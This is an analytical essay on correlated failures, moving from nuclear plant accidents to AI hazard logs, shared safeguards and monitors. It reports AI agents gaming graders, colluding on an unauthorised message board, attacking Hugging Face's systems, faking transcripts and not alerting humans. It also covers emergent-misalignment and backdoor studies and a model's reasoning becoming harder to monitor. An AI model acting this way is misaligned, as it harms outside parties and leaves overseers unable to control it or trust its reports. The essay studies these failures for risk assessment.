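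The fire spread through the wall into the reactor building. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear says it destroyed more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important for safety. Circuits in both divisions failed, which the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes as unexpected and a serious failure of the plant's safety programme. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's.

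The operators lowered the pressure in Unit 1 and kept the core covered by using a condensate booster pump, which normally helps supply the reactor with water during operation. Then the valves holding the pressure down failed closed, and the pump could not supply the reactor again until workers repaired the valves. Normal shutdown cooling did not start until 9:10 the next morning, according to an event sequence hosted by the NRC.

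The two divisions had separate pumps, but the cables that powered and controlled them ran close enough together for one fire to reach both. More reliable pumps would not have helped. The fire both created the need for emergency cooling and disabled the equipment that provided it. An analyst who multiplies the frequency of reactor shutdowns by the pumps' usual failure probability would miss this, because the pumps are far more likely to fail in a shutdown that starts with a cable fire.

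The NRC's review group (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) was fairly forgiving. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, it noted that the plant's construction permit dated from 1966 and its operating review from 1970 to 1972. Many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident then. That is a reasonable defence of the people involved. It also means a reviewer in 1972 would probably have seen nothing wrong with multiplying the failure probabilities of the two divisions.

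### Fukushima

At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, backup power came from outside lines, diesel generators, and batteries. The earthquake cut the outside lines and the diesels started, as their designers intended. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of the diesels, much of the switchgear that distributed their power, and some of the batteries.

The plant's design allowed up to eight hours on batteries while workers restored another supply. Recovery took nine days, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*, and three reactor cores overheated in the meantime. The chance of restoring power in time depended on what had cut it off. Eight hours may be plenty after an ordinary power cut, but after the tsunami workers faced wrecked equipment and debris, and several reactors needed help at once.

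A rare event of this kind can outweigh everything else in a risk calculation. The invented reactor with two diesels had a total core damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years, of which 10 came from losing outside power and both diesels with nobody restoring power in time. Suppose the analyst had left out a flood that happens once in 10,000 years and always cuts outside power, disables both diesels and prevents anyone from restoring power in time. The flood would add 100 per million, five times the original total. Even if she had calculated every other sequence correctly, she would have reported only a sixth of the risk.

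An air-cooled diesel in a separate building at Unit 6 survived and supplied power to Units 5 and 6, which both avoided core damage. Air-cooled diesels serving Units 2 and 4 also escaped the water, but they could not supply the reactors because their switchgear was flooded. These diesels were located and cooled differently from the others, but they still depended on equipment in the path of the same flood.

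### Separation, diversity and limits on credit

Physical separation is the most direct remedy for fires and leaks. In 1980 the NRC adopted rules to keep a fire from doing as much damage as the one at Browns Ferry. They require operators to protect redundant cables with fire barriers, or with distance and sprinklers, so that one path to a safe shutdown survives.

Separation is expensive to add to a finished plant, and operators have sometimes relied on people instead. According to an NRC staff assessment quoted by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, Browns Ferry complied with the rules except in some areas, where its operator counted on manual actions instead of separation. A manual action might be sending a worker to open a valve by hand, which can work, but smoke or confusion from the same fire may also delay the worker. Separation within a site also gives little protection against a flood that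 covers the whole site or a design fault shared by both pumps.

An operator can guard against shared design faults by using diverse equipment, such as pumps from two manufacturers or an electric pump alongside a steam-driven one. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that diversity reduces joint failures but does not make failures independent, since different designers can misunderstand the same requirement. Diverse equipment also needs more spare parts and training, which may lead to more maintenance mistakes.

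In a common-cause analysis, engineers look for whatever the safeguards share, such as a room, a power supply, cooling water, a supplier or a maintenance crew. They can then remove or weaken each link, for example by having different mechanics service two diesel generators in different weeks. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers already did this and suggested that software designers needed something similar. This analysis is probably the most useful remedy because it tells engineers where separation and diversity are worth paying for. But engineers can examine only the links they think of, and a short record with no joint failures is weak evidence that none are possible.

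A regulator can account for undiscovered links between failures by setting a floor on the failure probability an operator may claim. If the floor for any redundant system is 1 in 10,000, an operator who calculates 1 in a million for the two-channel shutdown system may claim only 1 in 10,000, unless the regulator accepts specific evidence for a lower figure. The floor is a judgement and may be too high for a simple system or too low for one with a serious common cause. It also gives the operator less reason to improve a system that has already reached it.

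The operator could also get around the floor by adding a second shutdown system and multiplying the two failure probabilities. If each system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per demand, the calculated chance of both failing would be 1 in 100 million, even though both might use the same sensors. The regulator would have to set another floor for the two systems combined, or require the operator to show what they have in common.

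## Shared root causes behind separate AI hazard entries

An AI developer's hazard log might have separate entries for cyber misuse (someone uses the model to break into computers), biological misuse (someone uses it to help make a pathogen), deception and unauthorised action, but one model produces all four hazards. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Replacing a valve in a machine leaves the pump as it was, but training meant to improve one of a model's behaviours can change the others, because the same weights produce its answers about viruses, the code it writes and its reports on its own work.

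Hazard logs for older AI systems rarely had separate entries that shared a root cause. A program that only reads X-rays may need an entry for missed tumours, but not one for cyberattacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most risk management standards written for AI address narrow systems like this and predate general-purpose models.

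Two entries can share a cause, either an ability of the model or a disposition, which is a tendency to behave a certain way across many situations. Cyber misuse depends mainly on how well the model can write attack code, since a human supplies the intention. Unauthorised action also depends on the model's dispositions, such as a tendency to cheat when a task is hard.

### One training run, many abilities

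People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes this correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. Researchers look for the same correlation in AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research institute Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to AI models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then looks for further sums that account for what is left. The first sum accounts for about half the variation, and its weights are all positive and fairly similar. A set of graduate-level science questions has a weight of 0.30, a set of hard mathematics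 problems 0.25, and a test of repairing real software 0.23. A model that is unusually good at one of these therefore tends to be good at the others.

Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject predicts its rank in another almost as well as it predicts its rank on a similar test.

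In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that one component explained about 75% of the variation in capability scores across dozens of language models. More capable models also tended to score higher on a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Those models are long out of date, but the second finding is more relevant to a hazard log than a correlation between mathematics and coding, because it directly covers several misuse entries.

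These figures probably overstate how closely the abilities are linked. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing old models with new ones raises the correlations. Most models also have scores for only some of the tests, so for the component analysis Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the models with the most similar results. This may make the pattern look tidier than it is. Other researchers have disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one.

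It is also unclear why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. There may be a single underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves everything, or there may be many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all.

Epoch AI found slight evidence for separate abilities in a second, much weaker component, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were good at carrying out computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the gains did not fully carry over. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not treat it as strong evidence.

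Whether a model's abilities in different fields are separate matters most to a developer who wants to remove one hazard. If they are separate, the developer could leave dangerous biology out of the training and still sell a model that is excellent at programming. If they are not, making the model better at programming will also make it better at biology. But a developer that trains each new model to be better at everything will raise the risk under several entries at once in either case.

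Suppose four misuse entries each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, and a new version of the model doubles all four. The total rises from 4 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000. If the developer thinks of the new version as a coding upgrade and reassesses only the cyber entry, it will record a total of only 5 in 1,000.

Real risks will not follow benchmark scores this neatly. A higher score may add no risk until the model can complete a difficult step that had stopped an attacker, and then the risk may rise sharply. Misuse also requires someone with a motive, and better training does not increase the number of people who have one.

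### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Dispositions can also spread from one entry to another. The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for programming help, answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

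The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. Its answers on unrelated subjects also included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, roughly meaning harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a larger set of questions the researchers fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

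Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough. It seems to have mattered that the answers would have harmed a user who had not asked for insecure code.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model that wrote insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. It gave misaligned answers to other questions almost only when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger could have checked the model against every entry in a hazard log and found no problems.

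Researchers later found the effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They reported misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, including in some small models.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified patterns of activity inside the model that became stronger after the harmful fine-tuning, including one they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how often the model gave misaligned answers, which supports the idea that insecure code and hostile advice can share an internal cause. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour, so a shared cause can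 make a problem easier to repair.

Cheating can arise in ordinary training, unlike the insecure-code experiment's examples, which no responsible developer would choose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Because the researchers had told the model about the cheats, the experiment does not show how often this would happen unprompted.

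The effect also varies a lot between models. It was weaker in an open model from Alibaba than in GPT-4o, and nearly absent in the smaller GPT-4o mini. Even the fine-tuned GPT-4o answered most questions normally. A developer who finds bad behaviour under one entry in a hazard log can't assume it will spread to all the others, but has good reason to test them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model that could use a computer and work on its own for a long time. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation.

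*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released publicly.

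The agents' behaviour would have belonged under several entries in a hazard log:

| Possible entry | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Cheating on tests | 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour showed interest in how the automatic scorer worked |
| Unauthorised action | About 700 agents took part in an attack outside their assigned tasks |
| Unauthorised cooperation | Agents sent over 70,000 messages and files |
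| Deception | At least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked |
| Failure to report | Between 3 and 6 agents considered alerting a human, and none did |

Most of this behaviour had the same aim, to get a passing score on a task that seemed impossible. An engineer who gave each of the five entries a 1 in 100 chance and multiplied those chances would have put the chance of all five at 1 in 10 billion.

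Tens of thousands of agents ran in the evaluation, and most never used the board, so the figure of 700 does not mean that most copies of the model would attack a company in ordinary use. The agents that did use the board were usually stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to use the board.

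### Shared weights or shared messages

Copies of a model are more alike than aircraft of the same type, which wear differently and may be maintained by different mechanics. The copies start with identical weights and differ only in their tasks, their instructions, what they encounter while working and the random choices in text generation. Testing 1,000 copies can show how often a behaviour occurs under the test conditions. But if those conditions never bring out a disposition, testing more copies adds no evidence about it, because either all of them have it or none does.

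The agents in the July incident also exchanged messages, so their shared weights may not explain why so many joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. A model could acquire the first three in training, but the last requires contact between agents.

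There is good evidence that training produced some of this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as the run went on. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat them. Serious forms of unauthorised communication also increased. Agents left notes for one another during training in May, and when OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in July and wiped an earlier board, other agents soon created new ones. The agent that started the main board did not know that another was already in use. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. Copies with the same abilities and dispositions would be expected to repeat each other's inventions without contact.

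Messages between agents also affected their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the board's agents to over 90% after one agent confirmed that it had found a way in. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. OpenAI described one agent that wrote that it should not harm outside systems, then paused. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

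The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part even though their weights differed from the internal model's, so identical weights were not necessary. However, both models came from OpenAI and may have learned similar habits in training.

A shared disposition and communication can also make each other more dangerous, because copies may share a readiness to follow a stranger's message. Suppose each of 500 isolated copies has a 1 in 500 chance of starting an attack, so that on average one does. If the copies can communicate, and each of the others has a 90% chance of joining an attack it reads about, about 450 will take part once one has started. The developer could keep an attack from spreading by isolating the copies properly or by training them to distrust such messages, but an isolated copy could still start one alone.

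To find out how much each cause contributed, someone would have to run the same copies on the same tasks with and without the message board. Wijk and colleagues could not do this, because they had no access to the internal model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although copies of it had joined the attack. They warned that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it reviewed and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

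OpenAI dealt with both causes. It strengthened the isolation between agents and began training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also locked away the internal model's weights and stopped training and using models derived from it, the nearest equivalent to grounding every aircraft of one type.

### Good and bad behaviour in different settings

The incident is also evidence against a single disposition behind every entry. Agents often reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive humans. When one agent suggested asking a dataset's owner for access by email, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), although both had been involved in a much larger intrusion. A few agents refused to take part in the attack.

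Behaviour also depended on the instructions and software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, though this result comes from OpenAI's own test on a single evaluation. An entry that gives one probability of unauthorised action without describing the model's setup could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100.

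Good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. In the Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating model standard safety training based on conversations. It then behaved well in conversation-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who looked only at the conversation results would have closed the deception entry too early.

### Twenty entries and one hidden disposition

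Suppose a model's hazard log lists 20 hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm that year is about 2.0%, and the chance that two or more do is about 0.02%.

Now suppose all 20 arise from a hidden disposition. There is a 1% chance that the model has it. If it does, each entry has a 10% chance of causing harm that year, and if it does not, none can. Each entry still has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall, so the log looks the same:

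P(at least one harm) = 0.01 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.9%

The table adds a case between these two, in which four unrelated dispositions each affect five entries. Each disposition has a 1% chance of being present.

| Cause of the 20 entries | Expected harms per year | At least one | Two or more | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.02 | 2.0% | 0.02% | About 1 in 65 billion |
| Four dispositions, five entries each | 0.02 | 1.6% | 0.3% | About 1 in 700,000 |
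| One disposition | 0.02 | 0.9% | 0.6% | About 1 in 2,300 |

As with the severe winters, a shared cause doesn't change the expected number of harms but makes them more likely to occur together. If a single disposition underlies the entries, two or more harms in a year are about 30 times as likely as they would be if the entries were independent.

Unlike a severe winter, a model's dangerous disposition may go unnoticed until it causes harm. With one disposition, a single incident proves that the disposition is present, and the probability of every other entry rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. If the model stays in use unchanged, the developer should expect about 1.9 harms a year from the other 19 entries. With four dispositions, the incident would raise the probability of only the four other entries that share its cause and leave the remaining 15 unchanged.

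An incident would be weaker evidence of the disposition if the entries also had unrelated causes. Suppose unrelated faults account for half of each entry's risk. The disposition still has a 1% chance of being present, but if present, it gives each entry only a 5% chance of causing harm. After one incident, the chance that the model has the disposition is about 50%. The risk from each other entry rises to about 2.5%, still 25 times its original level. A developer that fixes only the entry where the incident happened would leave almost all of this risk in place.

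A year without harm is similarly reassuring, but only if the disposition could have caused harm during that year. In the original case with one disposition, such a year would reduce the chance that the model has the disposition from 1% to about 0.12%, and each entry's risk to about 1 in 8,000. A year of ordinary requests would provide no evidence about whether a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger.

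The 1% is the least supported number in this calculation because nobody has a record of how often models have hidden dispositions. The calculation also leaves out safeguards, which may share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) tentatively concludes that many AI safety methods can fail under the same conditions.

A developer can at least look for groups of entries whose test results change together. It could run the tests for all 20 entries on the copies of a model it already saves at several points during training. If cheating, deception and unauthorised action rise together while biological knowledge does not, the first three should count as one group. The developer could also fine-tune a copy to behave badly in one entry, as Betley and colleagues did, and measure how far the others change. Neither test would find every shared cause, but after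 an incident in one entry, the developer would know which others to recheck first.

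## One safeguard counted against many AI hazards

Hazards can also be linked through their safeguards. An AI developer might rely on one monitor to catch cyber misuse, deception and unauthorised action, and list it as a safeguard for each. If the monitor stops working, all three risks rise at once, even if the hazards have nothing else in common.

### When a safeguard counts

In a layer of protection analysis, a chemical engineer takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its initiating cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. She may count a safeguard only if it is independent of the initiating cause and of every other safeguard she counts, can stop the accident by itself, and can be tested.

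Suppose a level controller on a storage tank fails once every ten years and lets the tank overfill (the figures are invented). An alarm prompts an operator to close the inlet, but this safeguard fails one time in 10. An automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The tank should then overflow once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm and the controller share a level sensor, and the controller usually fails because that sensor is faulty, the alarm will usually stay silent when the operator needs it. An analyst then can't count the alarm as a separate safeguard, and her estimate rises to one overflow in 1,000 years.

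This rule applies to one scenario at a time. If the same shut-off valve protects against ten different causes of overflow, it can pass the test ten times, and the basic method has no step for working out how a stuck valve would affect the total risk.

### Applying the rule to AI safeguards

An AI hazard can start with a user who wants to cause harm or with the model's own dispositions. A safeguard may be independent of one cause but not the other:

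| Safeguard | If a user wants to cause harm | If the model is disposed to misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Independent of the cause | Not independent, because the disposition is in the same weights |
| Classifiers, which screen requests and answers | Independent of the cause, but may miss the same requests as refusal training if both learned from the same examples | Mostly independent, but may not recognise behaviour that nobody expected |
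| A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning | Independent of the cause | Not independent, because it relies on the model to write down what it is doing |
| An isolated test environment | No protection once the public can use the model | Independent of the disposition, but not of the model's ability to break out |

Developers can also make one safeguard depend on another. OpenAI says it trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). This is sensible, but the extra refusals work only if the flagging does. An analyst who counted the flagging and the extra refusals as separate safeguards would count one detection twice.

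When a model misbehaves on its own, isolation comes closest to passing the test, because a locked network port works the same way whatever the model tends to do. But a model that is better at hacking may be both more likely to escape the test environment and more dangerous once outside it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

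### Ten hazards and one monitor

Suppose a model's hazard log lists ten hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year if nothing stops it. The developer counts the same monitor as a safeguard against all ten, and the monitor stops 99% of harms. The remaining risk from each hazard is then 0.01% a year, and the total is 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the monitor is ineffective against every hazard, perhaps because a new version of the model writes less of its reasoning down:

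total = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

The total is six times the original figure, and about 84% of it comes from the possibility that the monitor doesn't work at all.

The addition was correct. If every entry had included the 5% chance, each risk would have been about 6 in 10,000, and the ten would have added up to 0.6%. But an engineer who tests the monitor on her own hazard and sees it stop 99 of 100 harms will probably write down 99%. Her nine colleagues may do the same. Because they all tested the same monitor under similar conditions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

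Ten separate monitors, each with its own 5% chance of being ineffective, would give the same average risk but a different pattern:

| | One shared monitor | Ten separate monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms per year | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Chance that at least one monitor is ineffective | 5% | 40% |
| Total risk per year if exactly one is ineffective | 10% | 1.1% |

With separate monitors, the developer would probably have to deal with some failures, but each would leave only one hazard unmonitored. The shared monitor will probably work, but all ten hazards would go unmonitored if it failed.

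Reactor analysts have a measure of how much depends on one safeguard. Its risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would rise if the safeguard were absent:

risk achievement worth = total risk without the safeguard ÷ total risk with it

The monitor's worth is 10% ÷ 0.1%, or 100. In the invented reactor with a core damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years, the backup feedwater pumps have a worth of about 600. A developer can use a high value to identify which safeguard to examine most carefully, even if the estimated total risk looks low.

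The monitor's worth falls to about 17 when calculated from the corrected total of 0.6%, although the developer depends on the monitor just as much. The ratio falls because the corrected total already allows for the monitor failing. An analyst who is overconfident about a safeguard will therefore get a higher value than one who is realistic, which makes two developers' values hard to compare.

The corrected total also changes which improvement is worth making. If the developer improves the monitor so that it stops 99.9% of harms when it works, the total falls only from 0.60% to 0.51%. Halving the chance that the monitor is ineffective, from 5% to 2.5%, cuts the total to 0.35%. More tests of the usual kind help to increase the share of harms the monitor stops when it works. To reduce the chance that it is ineffective, the developer needs to find out when it stops working, for example by testing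 it again on each new version of the model.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

A developer could add more safeguards, but they help less if the same conditions defeat them. To find out how far AI safety techniques overlap in this way, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend against seven failure modes, which are conditions that could defeat a technique:

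- **Cost:** developers are unwilling to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability growth:** the model becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** the model starts pretending to share its developers' aims early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check each other cooperate against their developers.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour.
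- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The last column of this table follows the paper's own table:

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | All except cost and collusion |
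| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers using written rules | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except early deception, with cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust patterns of activity inside the model | Early deception and bad generalisation |
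| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and their combined work trains a stronger model | Cost and bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions instead of pursuing goals | Cost, with capability growth and collusion unclear |

The first three techniques overlap most, and human feedback shares all five of its failure modes with the other two. They share so many weaknesses partly because they are cheap and fit easily into existing training methods. A developer that lists human feedback and AI feedback as two safeguards against the same hazard should therefore claim little extra protection from the second.

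Cost differs from the other failure modes because it might keep a developer from using a technique but doesn't cause two techniques already in use to fail together. If cost is excluded, the table lists no definite failure modes for Scientist AI, though Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because bad generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly applies to both. But they knew of no leading model trained with debate, and it is an open question whether the two would work together.

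The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain, and its lists as incomplete. It is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which the table marks as safe from early deception and collusion while the text says that both could occur. The most important limitation for estimating total risk is that the table shows whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely that condition is. Two techniques that share five failure modes might rarely fail together if all five are rare.

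Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they consider promising as additional layers because both work so differently from the seven techniques.

### When one model checks another

Many monitors are language models themselves, so their value depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes as the model they check. Suppose a coding model makes a dangerous error in 10% of its tasks, and a reviewing model generally misses 10% of dangerous errors. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to what made the task hard, 1% of tasks end with an uncaught error. If the reviewer misses half of the coding model's errors because it shares the same misconceptions, 5% do.

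Two studies from 2025 suggest that shared mistakes are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with similar designs shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

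Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. They also found that a model grading answers tends to favour models whose mistakes resemble its own.

These results are like those of Knight and Leveson, whose programmers worked separately but still wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Choosing a reviewer from another developer should help, but less than a fully independent reviewer would. It would also mean showing confidential transcripts to a competitor.

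Both studies measured mistakes on questions and tasks with known answers. A monitor watching an agent has a different job, and it could spot an unauthorised action even if it would have made the same programming error as the agent. The models they tested are also more than a year old. If the trend has continued, today's leading models have more mistakes in common, but confirming this would require new measurements on actual monitoring work.

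Similarity between models is less of a problem when a developer uses them to test an isolated environment. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training systems. If these testers reason similarly to the models in training, they are more likely to find the escape routes those models would find. The tests would be misleading mainly if a newer model were more capable than the testers.

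### Astra's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

A safeguard can weaken when a developer changes the model, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" from previous models in how well monitors could use this text, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

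Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and was better at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from such tests and that it had seen no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at staying within security limits and its authorised tasks.

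OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but if the flags depended on readable reasoning, some of the drop could be because the monitor missed more. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If Astra received 40 flags, it could have misbehaved 50 times with the monitor still catching 80%, or 100 times with the monitor catching only 40%. The number of flags alone can't show which happened, though OpenAI's separate alignment tests make a real improvement more likely.

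OpenAI has since said that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Greater capability can therefore increase several hazards and also weaken the monitor that covers them, much as the Browns Ferry fire created a need for cooling equipment and also disabled it. In the example with ten hazards, suppose a new version of the model doubles each hazard from 1% to 2% and doubles the share of harms that the monitor misses from 1% to 2%. The total risk rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, not counting the chance that the monitor is useless. A developer that updated only its hazard estimates would expect 0.2%.

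OpenAI calls alignment its main means of preventing misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. Both can change with each new version. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its own actions and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

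Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed share this concern. They wrote to its board that models' written reasoning could become opaque to human supervisors, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI accuses the three of sharing sensitive information without following its procedures, but one of its research managers said he fully agreed with their recommendations.

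### How much independence OpenAI claims

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is a natural place to show that a developer's safeguards are independent. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

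The guidelines cover three groups of safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Avoid rewarding the model for cheating, and track whether it recognises that someone is testing it |
| Containment | Test the isolated environments repeatedly, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them |
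| Monitoring | Watch for misbehaviour as it happens, and automatically pause a run before it causes harm |

OpenAI recommends hiding the model's reasoning from the automated graders that decide its rewards. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good and deprive the monitor of the evidence it needs. Tamper-proof transcripts also preserve evidence, so investigators can reconstruct an incident even if an agent has tried to hide what it did.

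OpenAI makes modest claims about the independence of its safeguards. In August it called monitoring, alignment and security "reinforcing" safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says that several layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers' safeguards as "complementary". Safeguards can reinforce or complement each other while sharing a serious weakness, so none of these statements would justify multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities.

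Counting layers can also overstate the protection at any one time. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. This approach is sensible, but an analyst who counted every layer in full at both stages would include some layers at a stage when OpenAI itself trusts them less.

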